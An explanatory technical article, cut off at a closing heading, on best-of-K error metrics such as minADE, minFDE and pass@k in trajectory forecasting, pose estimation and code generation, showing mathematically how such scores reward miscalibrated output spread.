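# Best-of-K error metrics and claims about the worst outputs of generative models

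## What is a best-of-K metric, and why do researchers use it?

A best-of-K metric scores generative models, which can produce many different outputs for the same input. The evaluator takes K outputs, measures how far each is from the truth, and keeps only the smallest error. Researchers use it to score forecasts of traffic and pedestrian movement, and reconstructions of human poses and other three-dimensional shapes from flat images. A similar metric is standard for evaluating programs written by language models. Researchers also call the metric minimum over N (MoN) or best-of-N, and call it the variety loss when it is used to train a model.

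A good score means that at least one of the K outputs was close to the truth. But someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to use is worried about how often a single output will be bad enough to do serious harm. Because the score depends on the best output, it is not obvious that it can support a safety claim about the worst ones, or what further evidence that claim needs.

### Definitions

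For each input, a generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The input might be the last few seconds of a car's movement together with a map of the road, and the output a path for the next few seconds. A sample is one draw from that distribution. If x_1, …, x_K are K outputs for one input, y is what really happened and d is a measure of distance, then the best-of-K error is

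min over k = 1, …, K of d(x_k, y)

and a model's score is the average of this number over all the cases in a test set.

Researchers commonly use two distances to score predicted paths. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true positions, averaged over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step. minADE is the smallest ADE among the K paths, and minFDE is the smallest FDE. The miss rate, a coarser metric, is the share of test cases in which none of the K paths ends within a fixed distance of the true end point.

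Suppose that a car drives straight on for three seconds and that a model has offered three paths, with these errors in metres:

| Path | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |

Here minADE is 1.5 metres, from path A, and minFDE is 1.2 metres, from path B. With a threshold of 2 metres, the case is not a miss, because B ends within it. Path C could end 19 or 190 metres from the truth, or on a crowded pavement, without changing these scores, although the average of the three ADEs, 4.8 metres, would change.

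Published definitions differ in ways that affect the numbers. *Argoverse* (2019), which introduced a driving dataset, defines minADE as the average error of the path with the smallest final error, which would be 2.0 in the example instead of 1.5. Thresholds for a miss also vary. *Argoverse 2* (2023), on the successor dataset, defines a miss as a case where no path ends within 2.0 metres of the truth. The self-driving company Waymo sets separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error. Both limits grow with the road user's speed and with how far ahead the prediction is, according to the paper on its dataset, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). A survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, gives 2.0 metres for Waymo as well, which does not match Waymo's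 own description.

### Only one future is on record

Researchers keep the smallest error because the data show only one of several possible outcomes. A recording of a junction contains one future for each car, although the driver could have done several other things. Fan, Su and Guibas (2016) faced the same problem in *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction*, because a photograph does not determine the shape of an object's hidden side. They treated the truth as a probability distribution over shapes, with only one sample per image in the training data. They observed that a network trained with an ordinary loss tends to respond to this ambiguity by predicting a "mean" shape that averages the possibilities.

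For example, suppose that half the cars at a fork take the left branch and half take the right, and that the branches end 10 metres to either side of the centre line. One model predicts two paths, one along each branch. Whichever branch the next car takes, one path is exact and the other is 20 metres off, so the mean squared error is (0 + 400)/2 = 200. A second model predicts two paths down the middle, into the barrier. Each is 10 metres off, so the mean squared error is 100. The second model has the lower average error, even though no car ever follows its predicted paths. If only the smaller of each model's two squared errors counts, the first model does better, with an error of 0 against 100.

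This argument for the metric is sound if the evaluator wants to know whether the real outcome was among the candidates. The metric also rewards models for varied outputs, whether or not real outcomes vary as much.

### From point clouds to driving benchmarks

As a remedy, Fan and colleagues proposed feeding the network a random vector along with the image. Several random vectors produce several candidate shapes (point clouds, in their case), and the training loss counts only the candidate nearest to the recorded shape. They named this the Min-of-N loss and found that two candidates were enough for the network to explore the alternatives well.

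Motion forecasting soon had its own versions of the metric. *DESIRE* (2017), a system for predicting the paths of road users, reported an "oracle" error over its top-ranked samples. The name fits because choosing the most accurate sample in advance would require knowing the true path. DESIRE's single top-ranked sample had a higher error than models that predict one path directly, but its oracle error over a few samples was lower than theirs.

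Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*, used the rule to both train and test a model that forecasts pedestrians' paths. Their variety loss draws k paths and counts only the closest, which "encourages the network to hedge its bets". Their results roughly separate the effects of the two uses. For forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead, averaged over five datasets, the model trained without the variety loss had an ADE of 0.74 metres from one sample. Testing the same kind of model on the best of 20 samples lowered the ADE to 0.67, and training with the variety loss as well lowered it to 0.58. A plain recurrent network with a single forecast had an ADE of 0.70, so the model trained without the variety loss looked worse than this network when tested on one sample and better when tested on the best of 20.

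In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) listed uses of the best-of-K loss or metric in depth estimation, activity prediction and several other fields, but reported that they could find no theoretical analysis of it.

Large driving benchmarks then made the metric routine, and their tables show how much scores depend on K. In *Argoverse*, a simple method that copies the most similar recorded paths has a minFDE of 7.88 metres with one prediction, 4.53 with three and 3.29 with six. In *Argoverse 2*, the minFDE of a neural network called WIMP falls from 7.71 metres at K = 1 to 2.90 at K = 6, and its miss rate falls from 0.84 to 0.42. Only the number of predictions changes in each comparison. Waymo's researchers wrote in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that minADE "artificially improves"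 as that number increases. Comparisons therefore need a fixed K, and six has become the usual choice, as Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) note in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*.

Both benchmarks also require a confidence for each path, and neither now uses the minimum error alone as its main score. According to *MotionLM* (2023), the primary metric in Waymo's challenge for single road users is soft mAP, with minADE and minFDE as additional information. Soft mAP comes from object detection and penalizes confident predictions that end in the wrong place. The main score of Argoverse 2 is brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − p)² to the smallest final error, where p is the confidence of the path that came closest. If a model gave its best path a confidence of 0.2, this term adds 0.64 to the score. The other five paths affect the score only through the confidence they took away from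 the best one.

### The same idea for computer programs

For generated code, a program's error is 0 if it passes every test and 1 if it fails any. The usual best-of-k score is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k programs passes every test. The smallest of the k errors is 0 for those tasks and 1 for the rest, so pass@k is 1 minus the average best-of-k error. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) calls pass@k a principal evaluation metric. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translates pseudocode into programs. With a budget of 100 compilations per task, it succeeded on 44.7% of tasks, compared with 25.6% for the top-ranked translation alone.

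If each program passes with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each program has a probability p = 0.1 of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and a hundred make it almost certain, even though nine in ten programs fail on average.

Estimating pass@k takes some care. The obvious method is to measure the share of correct programs and put it into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives results that are consistently too low. The paper's alternative is to generate n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

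1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k programs picked from the n without replacement all fail. With 2 correct programs out of 10 and k = 3, the estimator gives 1 − 56/120, or 0.53, while the obvious method gives 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. Practice on n is uneven: *PythonSaga* (2024) mentions one evaluation that used 200 programs per task for open-source models and 20 for models behind a paid interface.

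In code generation, if tests exist before anyone uses the program, a developer can run all k candidates and discard the failures, as Kulal and colleagues did. Pass@k then measures how often the developer would get a program that passes. A car cannot choose among its forecasts this way, because when it has to brake or steer, the other vehicle's path is still in the future and nobody can tell which of the six forecasts will be closest to it.

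### Independent samples and chosen sets

The formula for pass@k assumes that the K samples are independent random draws from the model, as does the definition that Thiede and Brahma analyse. Many systems instead deliver a chosen set, in which the K outputs are selected together to cover the possibilities. The formula for best-of-K error is the same in both cases.

In *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting*, Ma, Inala and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with an intersection where 90% of the cars in the training data turn right and 10% go straight. They drew 100 independent samples from a forecasting model trained on these data, and none went straight. They then trained a second network to produce whole sets of paths, rewarding high likelihood under the forecasting model and end points that were far apart. Two paths from this network covered both manoeuvres.

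Independent sampling alone cannot explain the first result. A model that assigned the straight path its correct probability of 10% would miss it in all 100 draws only about 3 times in 100,000 (0.9^100), so this model must have assigned it a much lower probability. But with the usual six draws, even a model with the correct probabilities would produce no straight path 53% of the time. Choosing two paths as a set, instead of drawing them independently, avoids this problem.

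Systems on the driving benchmarks often choose the set of paths they report. Knoche and colleagues describe some that sample many paths and report the centres of K clusters, and others that generate 64 candidates and remove near-duplicates. Their own method samples from the model's distribution and then adjusts the reported end points to minimise the expected minFDE.

If 3 of 100 independent samples leave the road, then roughly 3% of the model's outputs for that input do so. We can't estimate this frequency from the same count in a chosen set, because the number of unusual paths in the set depends on the selection rule.

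### Sampling temperature

With independent samples, researchers also choose a sampling temperature T, which can change every probability without changing the model. The temperature replaces each probability p with a number proportional to p^(1/T), scaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Language model software gets the same result at every token (a word or piece of a word) by dividing the network's raw scores by T before turning them into probabilities. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, trace the parameter to work by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski in 1985 and give 0 to 2 as its typical range.

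Take a model with three possible outputs, one of them rare:

| Output | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99.0% | 90% | 70.3% |
| Occasional | 1.0% | 9% | 22.2% |
| Rare | 0.012% | 1% | 7.4% |

Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. At T = 0, the model in practice always picks the most likely token, so all K outputs are identical and a best-of-K score is the error of one output. If the rare output in the table is the harmful one, a user at T = 2 sees it about 600 times as often as a user at T = 0.5.

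Temperature is usually combined with other sampling settings, such as a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens. In their experiments, Peeperkorn and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, because text quality otherwise deteriorates quickly, especially at high temperatures. A statement about how often a model produces some output is incomplete unless it gives both the temperature and any such cut-offs.

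## Why does taking the smallest error reward varied outputs?

A model with widely varied outputs is more likely to produce at least one close to the truth, and the best-of-K score ignores the outputs that are far from it. A short calculation gives the size of this advantage and shows that the model with the best score often has the wrong probabilities.

### The expected smallest error

Suppose that a model draws K independent outputs for one input, and let F(t) be the probability that a single output has an error of at most t. The smallest of the K errors exceeds t only if all K errors do. Because the draws are independent,

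Pr(smallest error > t) = (1 − F(t))^K

The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding t. The expected best-of-K error is therefore

∫ from 0 to ∞ of (1 − F(t))^K dt

When K = 1, this is the ordinary average error. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, apply the first formula to simulations of how drivers follow the car ahead. They point out that searching through more random runs is more likely to turn up a rare one that matches the recorded drive by chance.

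Raising 1 − F(t) to a high power gives a value near zero except where F(t) is close to zero, at the low-error end. The table shows the height of the curve at four points of the error distribution.

| Share of outputs with an error of at most t | K = 1 | K = 6 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.000001 | below 10^−30 |
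| 90% | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 10^−20 | 10^−100 |

At K = 6, the worse half of the outputs hardly affects the result unless its errors are enormous. At K = 100, the result depends almost entirely on the best few per cent of outputs.

For example, suppose that one model is always 2 metres off, and that a second model's errors range evenly from 0 to 10 metres. The second model's expected best-of-K error is 10/(K + 1) metres, which is 5 metres at K = 1, 2 metres at K = 4, 1.4 metres at K = 6 and 0.5 metres at K = 20. The first model stays at 2 metres for every K because all its outputs have the same error. From K = 5 onwards the second model has the better score, although its average error is two and a half times as large. If the worst tenth of its outputs were 1,000 metres off instead of 9 to 10, its average error would rise from 5 metres to 104, but its best-of-six error would rise by only about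 a millimetre.

### An event with two possible outcomes

The best possible model is easiest to find for an event that either happens or does not, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The event happens with probability q, and the model generates it with probability p. An output has an error of 0 if it matches what happened and 1 if it does not.

If the event occurs, the best-of-K error is 1 only when all K outputs leave it out, which has probability (1 − p)^K. If it does not occur, the error is 1 only when all K outputs contain it, which has probability p^K. The expected score is

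S(p) = q(1 − p)^K + (1 − q)p^K

To find the p with the lowest score for K of 2 or more, set the derivative to zero:

q(1 − p)^(K−1) = (1 − q)p^(K−1)

Rearranging gives the odds of the best p:

p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(K−1))

The formula gives p = q, a calibrated model, if K = 2 or q is one half. For any other q, a K of 3 or more moves the odds towards 1 and therefore p towards one half, as sampling from a calibrated model at temperature K − 1 would. With K = 1, the score is q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so the best model always produces the more likely outcome.

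For an event with a true probability of 1%, the results are:

| K | Best p | Score with the best p | Score of the calibrated model (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0198 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 0.0083 | 0.0097 |
| 6 | 28.5% | 0.0019 | 0.0094 |
| 20 | 44.0% | 0.0000002 | 0.0082 |
| 100 | 48.8% | below 10^−30 | 0.0037 |

With the usual six outputs, the best-scoring model produces the event about 28 times as often as it occurs, and its score is five times better than the calibrated model's. But a single output from the best-scoring model is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 2% for the calibrated model.

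The distortion is so large because false outputs add almost nothing to the error as long as one of the six is right. A model that produces the event 10% of the time includes it in 47% of its sets of six. When the event does not happen, the chance that all six outputs contain it is one in a million. Raising p further keeps lowering the expected error until the risk of missing a real event balances the risk that all six outputs contain a false one.

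Less extreme events give smaller distortions. Ma, Inala and colleagues used the example of an intersection where 10% of cars go straight. With six independent samples, a model scores best at such an intersection if it sends 39% of cars straight.

Thiede and Brahma give the same explanation for outputs that vary continuously. Adding a sample to a region that already has many reduces the expected error only slightly, while adding one to an unlikely region guards against a large error if the true output falls there. They warn that comparing models with the metric can be problematic because it "rewards a model that learned a less sharp distribution", particularly if only some of the models were trained with the variety loss. For continuous outputs, the size of the distortion also depends on the number of dimensions.

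### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists faced a version of this problem long before generative models existed. *The Material Theory of Induction*, a book on the philosophy of science, recounts how the meteorologist Glenn Brier tried around 1950 to stop weather forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system". If a forecaster has to name a single temperature, the best choice depends on how the employer scores the forecast. It is the most probable temperature if only exact hits count, the median under mean absolute error, and the mean under root-mean-square error. Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and score them so that a forecaster could not do better than to report how often each kind of weather actually occurs.

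Statisticians now call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Let S(P, y) be the penalty that a predicted distribution P receives when y happens. The rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution Q, no prediction has a lower expected penalty than Q. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected penalty. Because the definition concerns averages, a single observation can favour a wrong distribution by chance, as Zhou and colleagues note.

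For a two-outcome event, the best-of-two score equals the expected Brier score, a widely used proper scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) give its expected value in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. In the notation above, it is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is S(p) with K = 2. With K = 1, S(p) is the expected absolute difference, which Buja and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule.

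In *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024) prove that, for an event with two outcomes, the best-of-K metric is strictly proper only at K = 2. At K = 1, the best predicted probability p is 0 or 1. At K = 3 or more, the best p lies between the true probability and one half, unless the true probability is one half, and it approaches one half as K grows.

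The exception at K = 2 disappears when there are three outcomes. Suppose their true probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, and an output again has an error of 0 or 1. The expected score is the sum of q_i(1 − p_i)^K over the outcomes, where q_i is an outcome's true probability and p_i is the probability the model gives it. At K = 2, the model with the lowest expected score has probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, which overstates the probability of the most common outcome. At K = 3 the best model has about 48%, 26% and 26%, and at K = 6 about 39%, 30% and 30%. The true probabilities don't get the best score at any of these values of K, so a benchmark's organisers can't repair the metric by choosing K well.

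Shahroudi and colleagues prove that the ADE over all of a model's samples is also improper, so going back to the average error would not help. If the truth follows a normal distribution, a model that always outputs the centre has an expected error about 29% lower than a model with the correct distribution. The average error favours too little variation, for the same reason that the best p at K = 1 is 0 or 1.

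They also show that if a model's outputs cover every possible outcome, however unevenly, its best-of-K error approaches zero as K grows. In simulations with up to about 28,000 samples per case, the error approached zero for the correct forecast, but also for forecasts with the wrong centre or far too much spread. With enough samples, the metric therefore stops distinguishing a good model from a bad one that produces every possible outcome at least occasionally.

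Even at moderate K, the number of samples can affect the score more than the quality of the forecast does. In *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, Shahroudi and Kull simulated short paths and compared a correct forecast with one that had too little spread. As K rose from 50 to 300, minFDE fell from 2.0 to 0.4 for the correct forecast and from 2.9 to 0.8 for the faulty one (in hundredths of the simulation's unit of length). The correct forecast always had the lower minFDE at equal K, but the faulty forecast with 100 samples scored 1.8, better than the correct one with 50.

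In most statistical work, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity. Zhou and colleagues stress that increasing K in a best-of-K score also changes which model has the best expected score. A team that increases K from 6 to 20 to reduce noise therefore changes what the test measures. The energy score, one of the strictly proper alternatives without this defect, is the main criterion of *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the movements of wild animals.

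### Is covering rare outcomes worth the distortion?

Defenders of the metric reasonably argue that a planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path, must account for the possibility that the pedestrian steps out. Only 6% of the sets of six independent outputs include this possibility when p = 1%, compared with 87% when p = 28.5%. Overlooking the pedestrian could kill someone, while slowing down needlessly delays the car by a few seconds. On this view, the metric measures what matters. *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of airborne obstacles, describes this as "coverage of the ground truth by any mixture component", where a mixture component is one of the separate possibilities that the model combines.

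Language models show a similar effect. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that as models were trained longer to solve mathematical problems at the first attempt, their success rate with many attempts per problem fell. The paper attributes this to overconfidence. The models were highly confident in some wrong answers, so further attempts at those problems were likely to repeat the same wrong answer. As with generated code, more variation is a real improvement if software can discard the wrong answers.

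The argument is weaker if whoever receives the outputs also relies on how often each one appears. Thiede and Brahma describe a planner that does this by turning the probability that another road user will be at each place into a penalty, then looking for the path with the lowest total penalty. If a collision is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 2%. If a pedestrian steps out 1% of the time and the model puts the probability at 28.5%, the car brakes for every such pedestrian. The model can also understate a danger. If a cyclist crosses the car's path 99% of the time, the best-scoring model at K = 6 gives a 28.5% chance that the road will be clear, when the true chance is 1%. *Social-Implicit*, a paper on forecasting pedestrians, makes the general point that motion planning and collision avoidance "need a complete view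 of the predictions", which the single closest sample does not provide.

A model can cover rare outcomes without reporting false frequencies by producing a chosen set of outputs, each with its own probability, such as "steps out, 1%" and "stays on the pavement, 99%". In the two-outcome case, such a set has a best-of-K error of exactly zero, compared with 0.0019 for the best model that draws six independent samples. *Branch-JEPA* (2026), a forecasting system that outputs a limited number of weighted paths, shows one way to score such a set. Its evaluation includes measures that weight each path by its stated probability, so the system can include an unlikely path without presenting it as a common one.

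Knoche and colleagues likewise keep the model's distribution separate from the outputs they report. Choosing whole paths for minADE this way requires a distribution over complete paths, but many systems predict each time step separately or produce a fixed set of K paths directly. Knoche and colleagues therefore focus on metrics for the end point.

Another possible reply is to let the metric distort the frequencies and correct them afterwards. In the two-outcome case, this means raising the model's odds to the power K − 1, which turns 28.5% back into 1% at K = 6. This is less safe than storing the right probabilities from the start, because it works only if training has reached the best-scoring p almost exactly. A model that stopped at 20% would give a corrected figure of 0.1%, and one that stopped at 35% would give 4.3%. Thiede and Brahma propose corrections of this kind for continuous outputs,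 but warn that they can make a forecast worse if, for example, K was too small or the developers combined the variety loss with another loss.

### If the rare event is a severe output

The calculation does not depend on whether the rare event is harmful. Suppose that 1% of the human replies in a dataset are abusive, and that a developer generates six replies from each language model and chooses the model for which all six least often fail to match the recorded reply in being abusive or not. The model with the best possible score has one fifth of the error of a calibrated model, but it writes an abusive reply 28.5% of the time. A user who receives a single reply from it therefore gets abuse about 28 times as often as it occurs in the data.

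This incentive exists only if severe outputs occur in the ground-truth data. If they never do, q is 0 and the expected score is p^K, which is lowest for a model that never produces them. But the penalty for producing them is tiny. At K = 6, a model that writes an abusive reply one time in ten has an expected score of 0.000001, while a model that never writes one has a score of 0.

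## When does the reward favour too much spread, and when too little?

For an event with two outcomes, any K of 3 or more makes the best-scoring model produce the rarer outcome too often. For paths and poses, which consist of continuous coordinates, the best-scoring model's outputs vary more than reality does if K is large relative to the number of coordinates. If K is relatively small, they vary less, sometimes by half or more.

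### The square-root theorem

Thiede and Brahma considered a model that could learn any distribution from the best-of-K loss. They proved that, for large K, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probability density (probability per unit of length, area or volume) is approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled so that the total probability is 1.

Taking the square root of the density narrows the gap between common and rare outcomes. If one outcome's real density is a hundredth of another's, its density in the best-scoring model is a tenth of the other's. If the real distribution is normal, the best-scoring model's distribution is also normal, with a standard deviation 41% larger.

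The proof divides a line of possible outcomes into narrow bins. Suppose that bin i has a true probability T_i and that the model gives it a probability P_i. About K·P_i of the K samples land in this bin, so the nearest sample to a true outcome there is at an average distance proportional to 1/(K·P_i). The expected loss is then proportional to

sum over all bins of T_i / (K·P_i)

Adding a little probability to a bin lowers this sum at a rate proportional to T_i/P_i². At the optimum, the rate is the same in every bin, since otherwise moving probability from one bin to another would lower the sum. P_i is therefore proportional to the square root of T_i.

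Thiede and Brahma checked the result with a standard normal distribution and K = 256. They drew 50,000 true values, then drew the 256 samples from the same density raised to the power k, and repeated this 100 times for each k. The best-of-K error was lowest at k = 0.5, to within the precision of their search.

This test involved no learning, so they also trained a small neural network with K = 128 on outcomes with two peaks. The network's outputs spread too widely. Squaring its density, which undoes a square root, reduced its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution to 0.019, from 0.128. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. Training worked well only if K started low and rose gradually. With K = 128 from the start, the network predicted the outer peaks poorly.

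### The exponent depends on the dimension

The theorem covers outputs with any number of dimensions, but the proof treats only one. A closing remark extends the proof to more dimensions if the expected distance to the nearest sample falls in proportion to 1/K. This condition fails for ordinary distances in two or more dimensions, because halving that distance takes twice as many samples on a line, four times as many in a plane and 2^d times as many in d dimensions.

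A more general calculation takes this into account. Let f be the true density and g the density from which the model draws its samples. A small ball of radius t around the true outcome y has a volume of V·t^d, where V is a constant, so one sample lands in it with probability of about g(y)·V·t^d. The probability that all K samples miss it is

(1 − g(y)·V·t^d)^K ≈ exp(−K·g(y)·V·t^d)

The distance to the nearest sample is therefore typically proportional to (K·g(y))^(−1/d). Suppose that the metric raises this distance to a power r, with r = 1 for plain distance and r = 2 for squared distance. Averaged over true outcomes, the score is proportional to

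K^(−r/d) · ∫ f(y) · g(y)^(−r/d) dy

As with the bins, the lowest score requires that extra probability be worth the same everywhere. This makes f(y)·g(y)^(−r/d − 1) a constant, so

g(y) is proportional to f(y)^(d/(d+r))

With d = 1 and r = 1, the exponent is one half and the result is Thiede and Brahma's. The square root is also right in higher dimensions if r happens to equal d, as with squared distance in a plane. For plain distance in more than one dimension, it overstates the distortion:

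| Dimensions | Exponent for plain distance | Best standard deviation for a normal distribution (true value = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 45 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

When K is very large, the excess spread is therefore large in one or two dimensions and slight in 45 dimensions. Sampling from a calibrated model at a temperature of 1 + r/d would have the same effect.

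The exponent comes from an older problem, that of representing a whole distribution by a limited number of fixed points. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007) reports a result by P. L. Zador for squared distance. With the best placement of n points, the error falls as n^(−2/d), and the exponent d/(d+2) appears in the constant. *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2026) gives the general version, in which the density of the best points approaches the true density raised to d/(d+r). This result is for chosen points, but the exponent is the same for independent samples because the distance to the nearest point shrinks with K at the same rate.

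Even a perfectly chosen set has too many points in unlikely regions. In *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce 20 points on a square, correcting only the point closest to the true outcome each time. For one input, 45% of the true outcomes fell in a tight cluster in one corner, and the network covered this cluster with a single point. Counting points would give the cluster a probability of 5%, but the network also learned a probability for each point.

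### Highway and pedestrian data

Thiede and Brahma also measured the excess spread on recordings of vehicles on the I-80 highway in California. They trained a forecasting network with K = 100, estimated the density of its predicted positions at each of three time steps, and raised this density to various exponents to see which best fitted the recorded positions. The best exponents were 1.88, 2.12 and 2.12, and the best single exponent for all three steps was 2.00. On separate test data, the correction increased the average log likelihood (the logarithm of the density given to what happened) at every step, including from −5.50 to −5.12 at the third.

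The square-root theorem predicts an exponent of 2 in one dimension. The general formula predicts 1.5 for a position in a plane, and less for a whole path. Vehicles on a highway may come close to the one-dimensional case, since their speed is much less certain than their lane. But the best exponent also corrects for any excess spread from other causes, such as an imperfect network or smoothing in the density estimate, so the match is weaker evidence for the theorem than the normal simulation is.

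The results for pedestrians were less regular. For a Social GAN model, which combines the variety loss with another loss, the best exponent was 2.50 at the first step, 1.63 at the second and below 1 at the third. An exponent below 1 would widen the forecast instead of narrowing it. Thiede and Brahma suggest that too many of the true positions lay where the model had put little probability.

### Too few samples for the dimension

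The small-ball calculation assumes that the nearest sample is close to the truth. If K is small, the nearest sample may be far away, and a wide distribution wastes most of its samples. With K = 1 and squared distance, the best model always outputs the mean.

The case K = 2 has an exact solution for a one-dimensional normal distribution. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the model's is σ, the expected squared error of the closer sample is

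1 + σ² − (2/π)·σ·√(2 + σ²)

The expected error is lowest at σ = 0.54, where it equals 0.77. The calibrated model, with σ = 1, has an expected error of 0.90, and a model that always outputs the mean has an error of 1. The best-scoring model has just over half the true spread, although for very large K it would have 1.73 times the true spread.

More dimensions make the shortage of samples worse. Suppose that the truth lies at a distance of 1 from a known centre, in an unknown direction, and that the model places K samples in random directions, all at a distance a from the centre. The sample closest in direction to the truth, at an angle θ from it, has the smallest error when a = cos θ. In three dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The largest of K such cosines averages (K − 1)/(K + 1), and setting a to this average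 gives the lowest expected squared error. With six samples, the best distance is 0.71, less than the true distance of 1.

Pronzato and Zhigljavsky give a formula for the best distance in any number of dimensions, again for squared error and for samples that all lie at one distance from the centre. As a fraction of the average true distance, it gives:

| K | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 45 dimensions |
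|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

In 45 dimensions, almost all random directions are nearly at right angles to the truth. Even the closest of 200 random directions is typically about 66 degrees away, so the metric favours samples that stay near the centre.

One of Thiede and Brahma's tests conflicts with these figures. They repeated their search for the best exponent with a ten-dimensional normal distribution and found values close to 0.5 even for small K, a result they call surprising. An exponent of 0.5 means 41% too much spread. The formula gives a best distance of 0.77 at K = 256, which is too little spread, and even with unlimited samples the exponent should be 0.91. The ten-dimensional result does not support the claim that the square root holds in any dimension. In a later simulation, extra dimensions had the opposite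 effect.

Pierzchlewicz, Cotton and colleagues (2022) ran that simulation in *Multi-Hypothesis 3D Human Pose Estimation Metrics Favor Miscalibrated Distributions*. The paper is about reconstructing a three-dimensional body pose from joint positions in a flat image. Many poses can produce the same image, especially if some joints are hidden. The usual best-of-K metric, minMPJPE, is the smallest mean distance between predicted and true joint positions.

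To isolate the effect of the metric, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. They gave the model the correct mean and adjusted only its standard deviation to minimise the best-of-K error, for different numbers of dimensions and samples. The standard deviation that minimised the error rose with the number of samples, eventually exceeding the true one, but adding dimensions lowered it.

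The combination closest to pose estimation has 200 samples and 45 dimensions, enough for 15 joints with three coordinates each. In this case, the standard deviation with the best minMPJPE was below 0.5, so the best-scoring model was overconfident. It beat the true distribution on minMPJPE but gave the true outcomes a lower likelihood.

### How fast K would have to grow

The same 200 samples are nearly enough in three dimensions and far too few in 45. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky work out how quickly the number of samples has to increase with the dimension d. They assume that, as d grows, nearly all true outcomes lie at about the same distance R₀ from the centre. This holds for a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, once its scale is adjusted to keep the typical distance fixed. The best distance R for the samples then approaches one of three limits:

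| Growth of K with the dimension d | Best distance R | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than any exponential | 0 | R₀ |
| Exponential, K ≈ λ^d with λ above 1 | R₀·√(1 − 1/λ²) | R₀/λ |
| Faster than any exponential | R₀ | 0 |

If K grows more slowly than any exponential in d, for example as d² or d^10, the samples eventually do no better than a single guess at the centre. The limits are the same for any power r used in the metric.

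For 200 samples in 45 dimensions, λ is 200^(1/45), or about 1.12, and the middle row gives a best distance of about 0.46 of the true one. This is only a rough guide to the pose simulation, because the row gives a limit for very high dimensions and describes samples that all lie on one sphere, while Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used normal distributions. The finite formula behind the earlier table gives 0.40 for the same case. Both results point to a best spread of less than half the true one.

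The remaining error in this case is about 0.89R₀, so 200 samples improve on a single guess at the centre by only about 11%. K would have to be about 10^16 for the best distance to reach 0.9 of the true one.

The large-K exponent is therefore of little practical use in high dimensions. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky give an example with a ten-dimensional normal distribution, 1,000 samples and distances raised to the fifth power. Sampling from the distribution that would be best for unlimited K gives an expected error about 28% higher than the lowest possible with independent samples.

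Real poses differ from these idealised distributions because a body's joints constrain each other and an image leaves depth more uncertain than height or width. The uncertainty may therefore have fewer than 45 effective dimensions, which would make the shortage of samples less severe.

### A test on human poses

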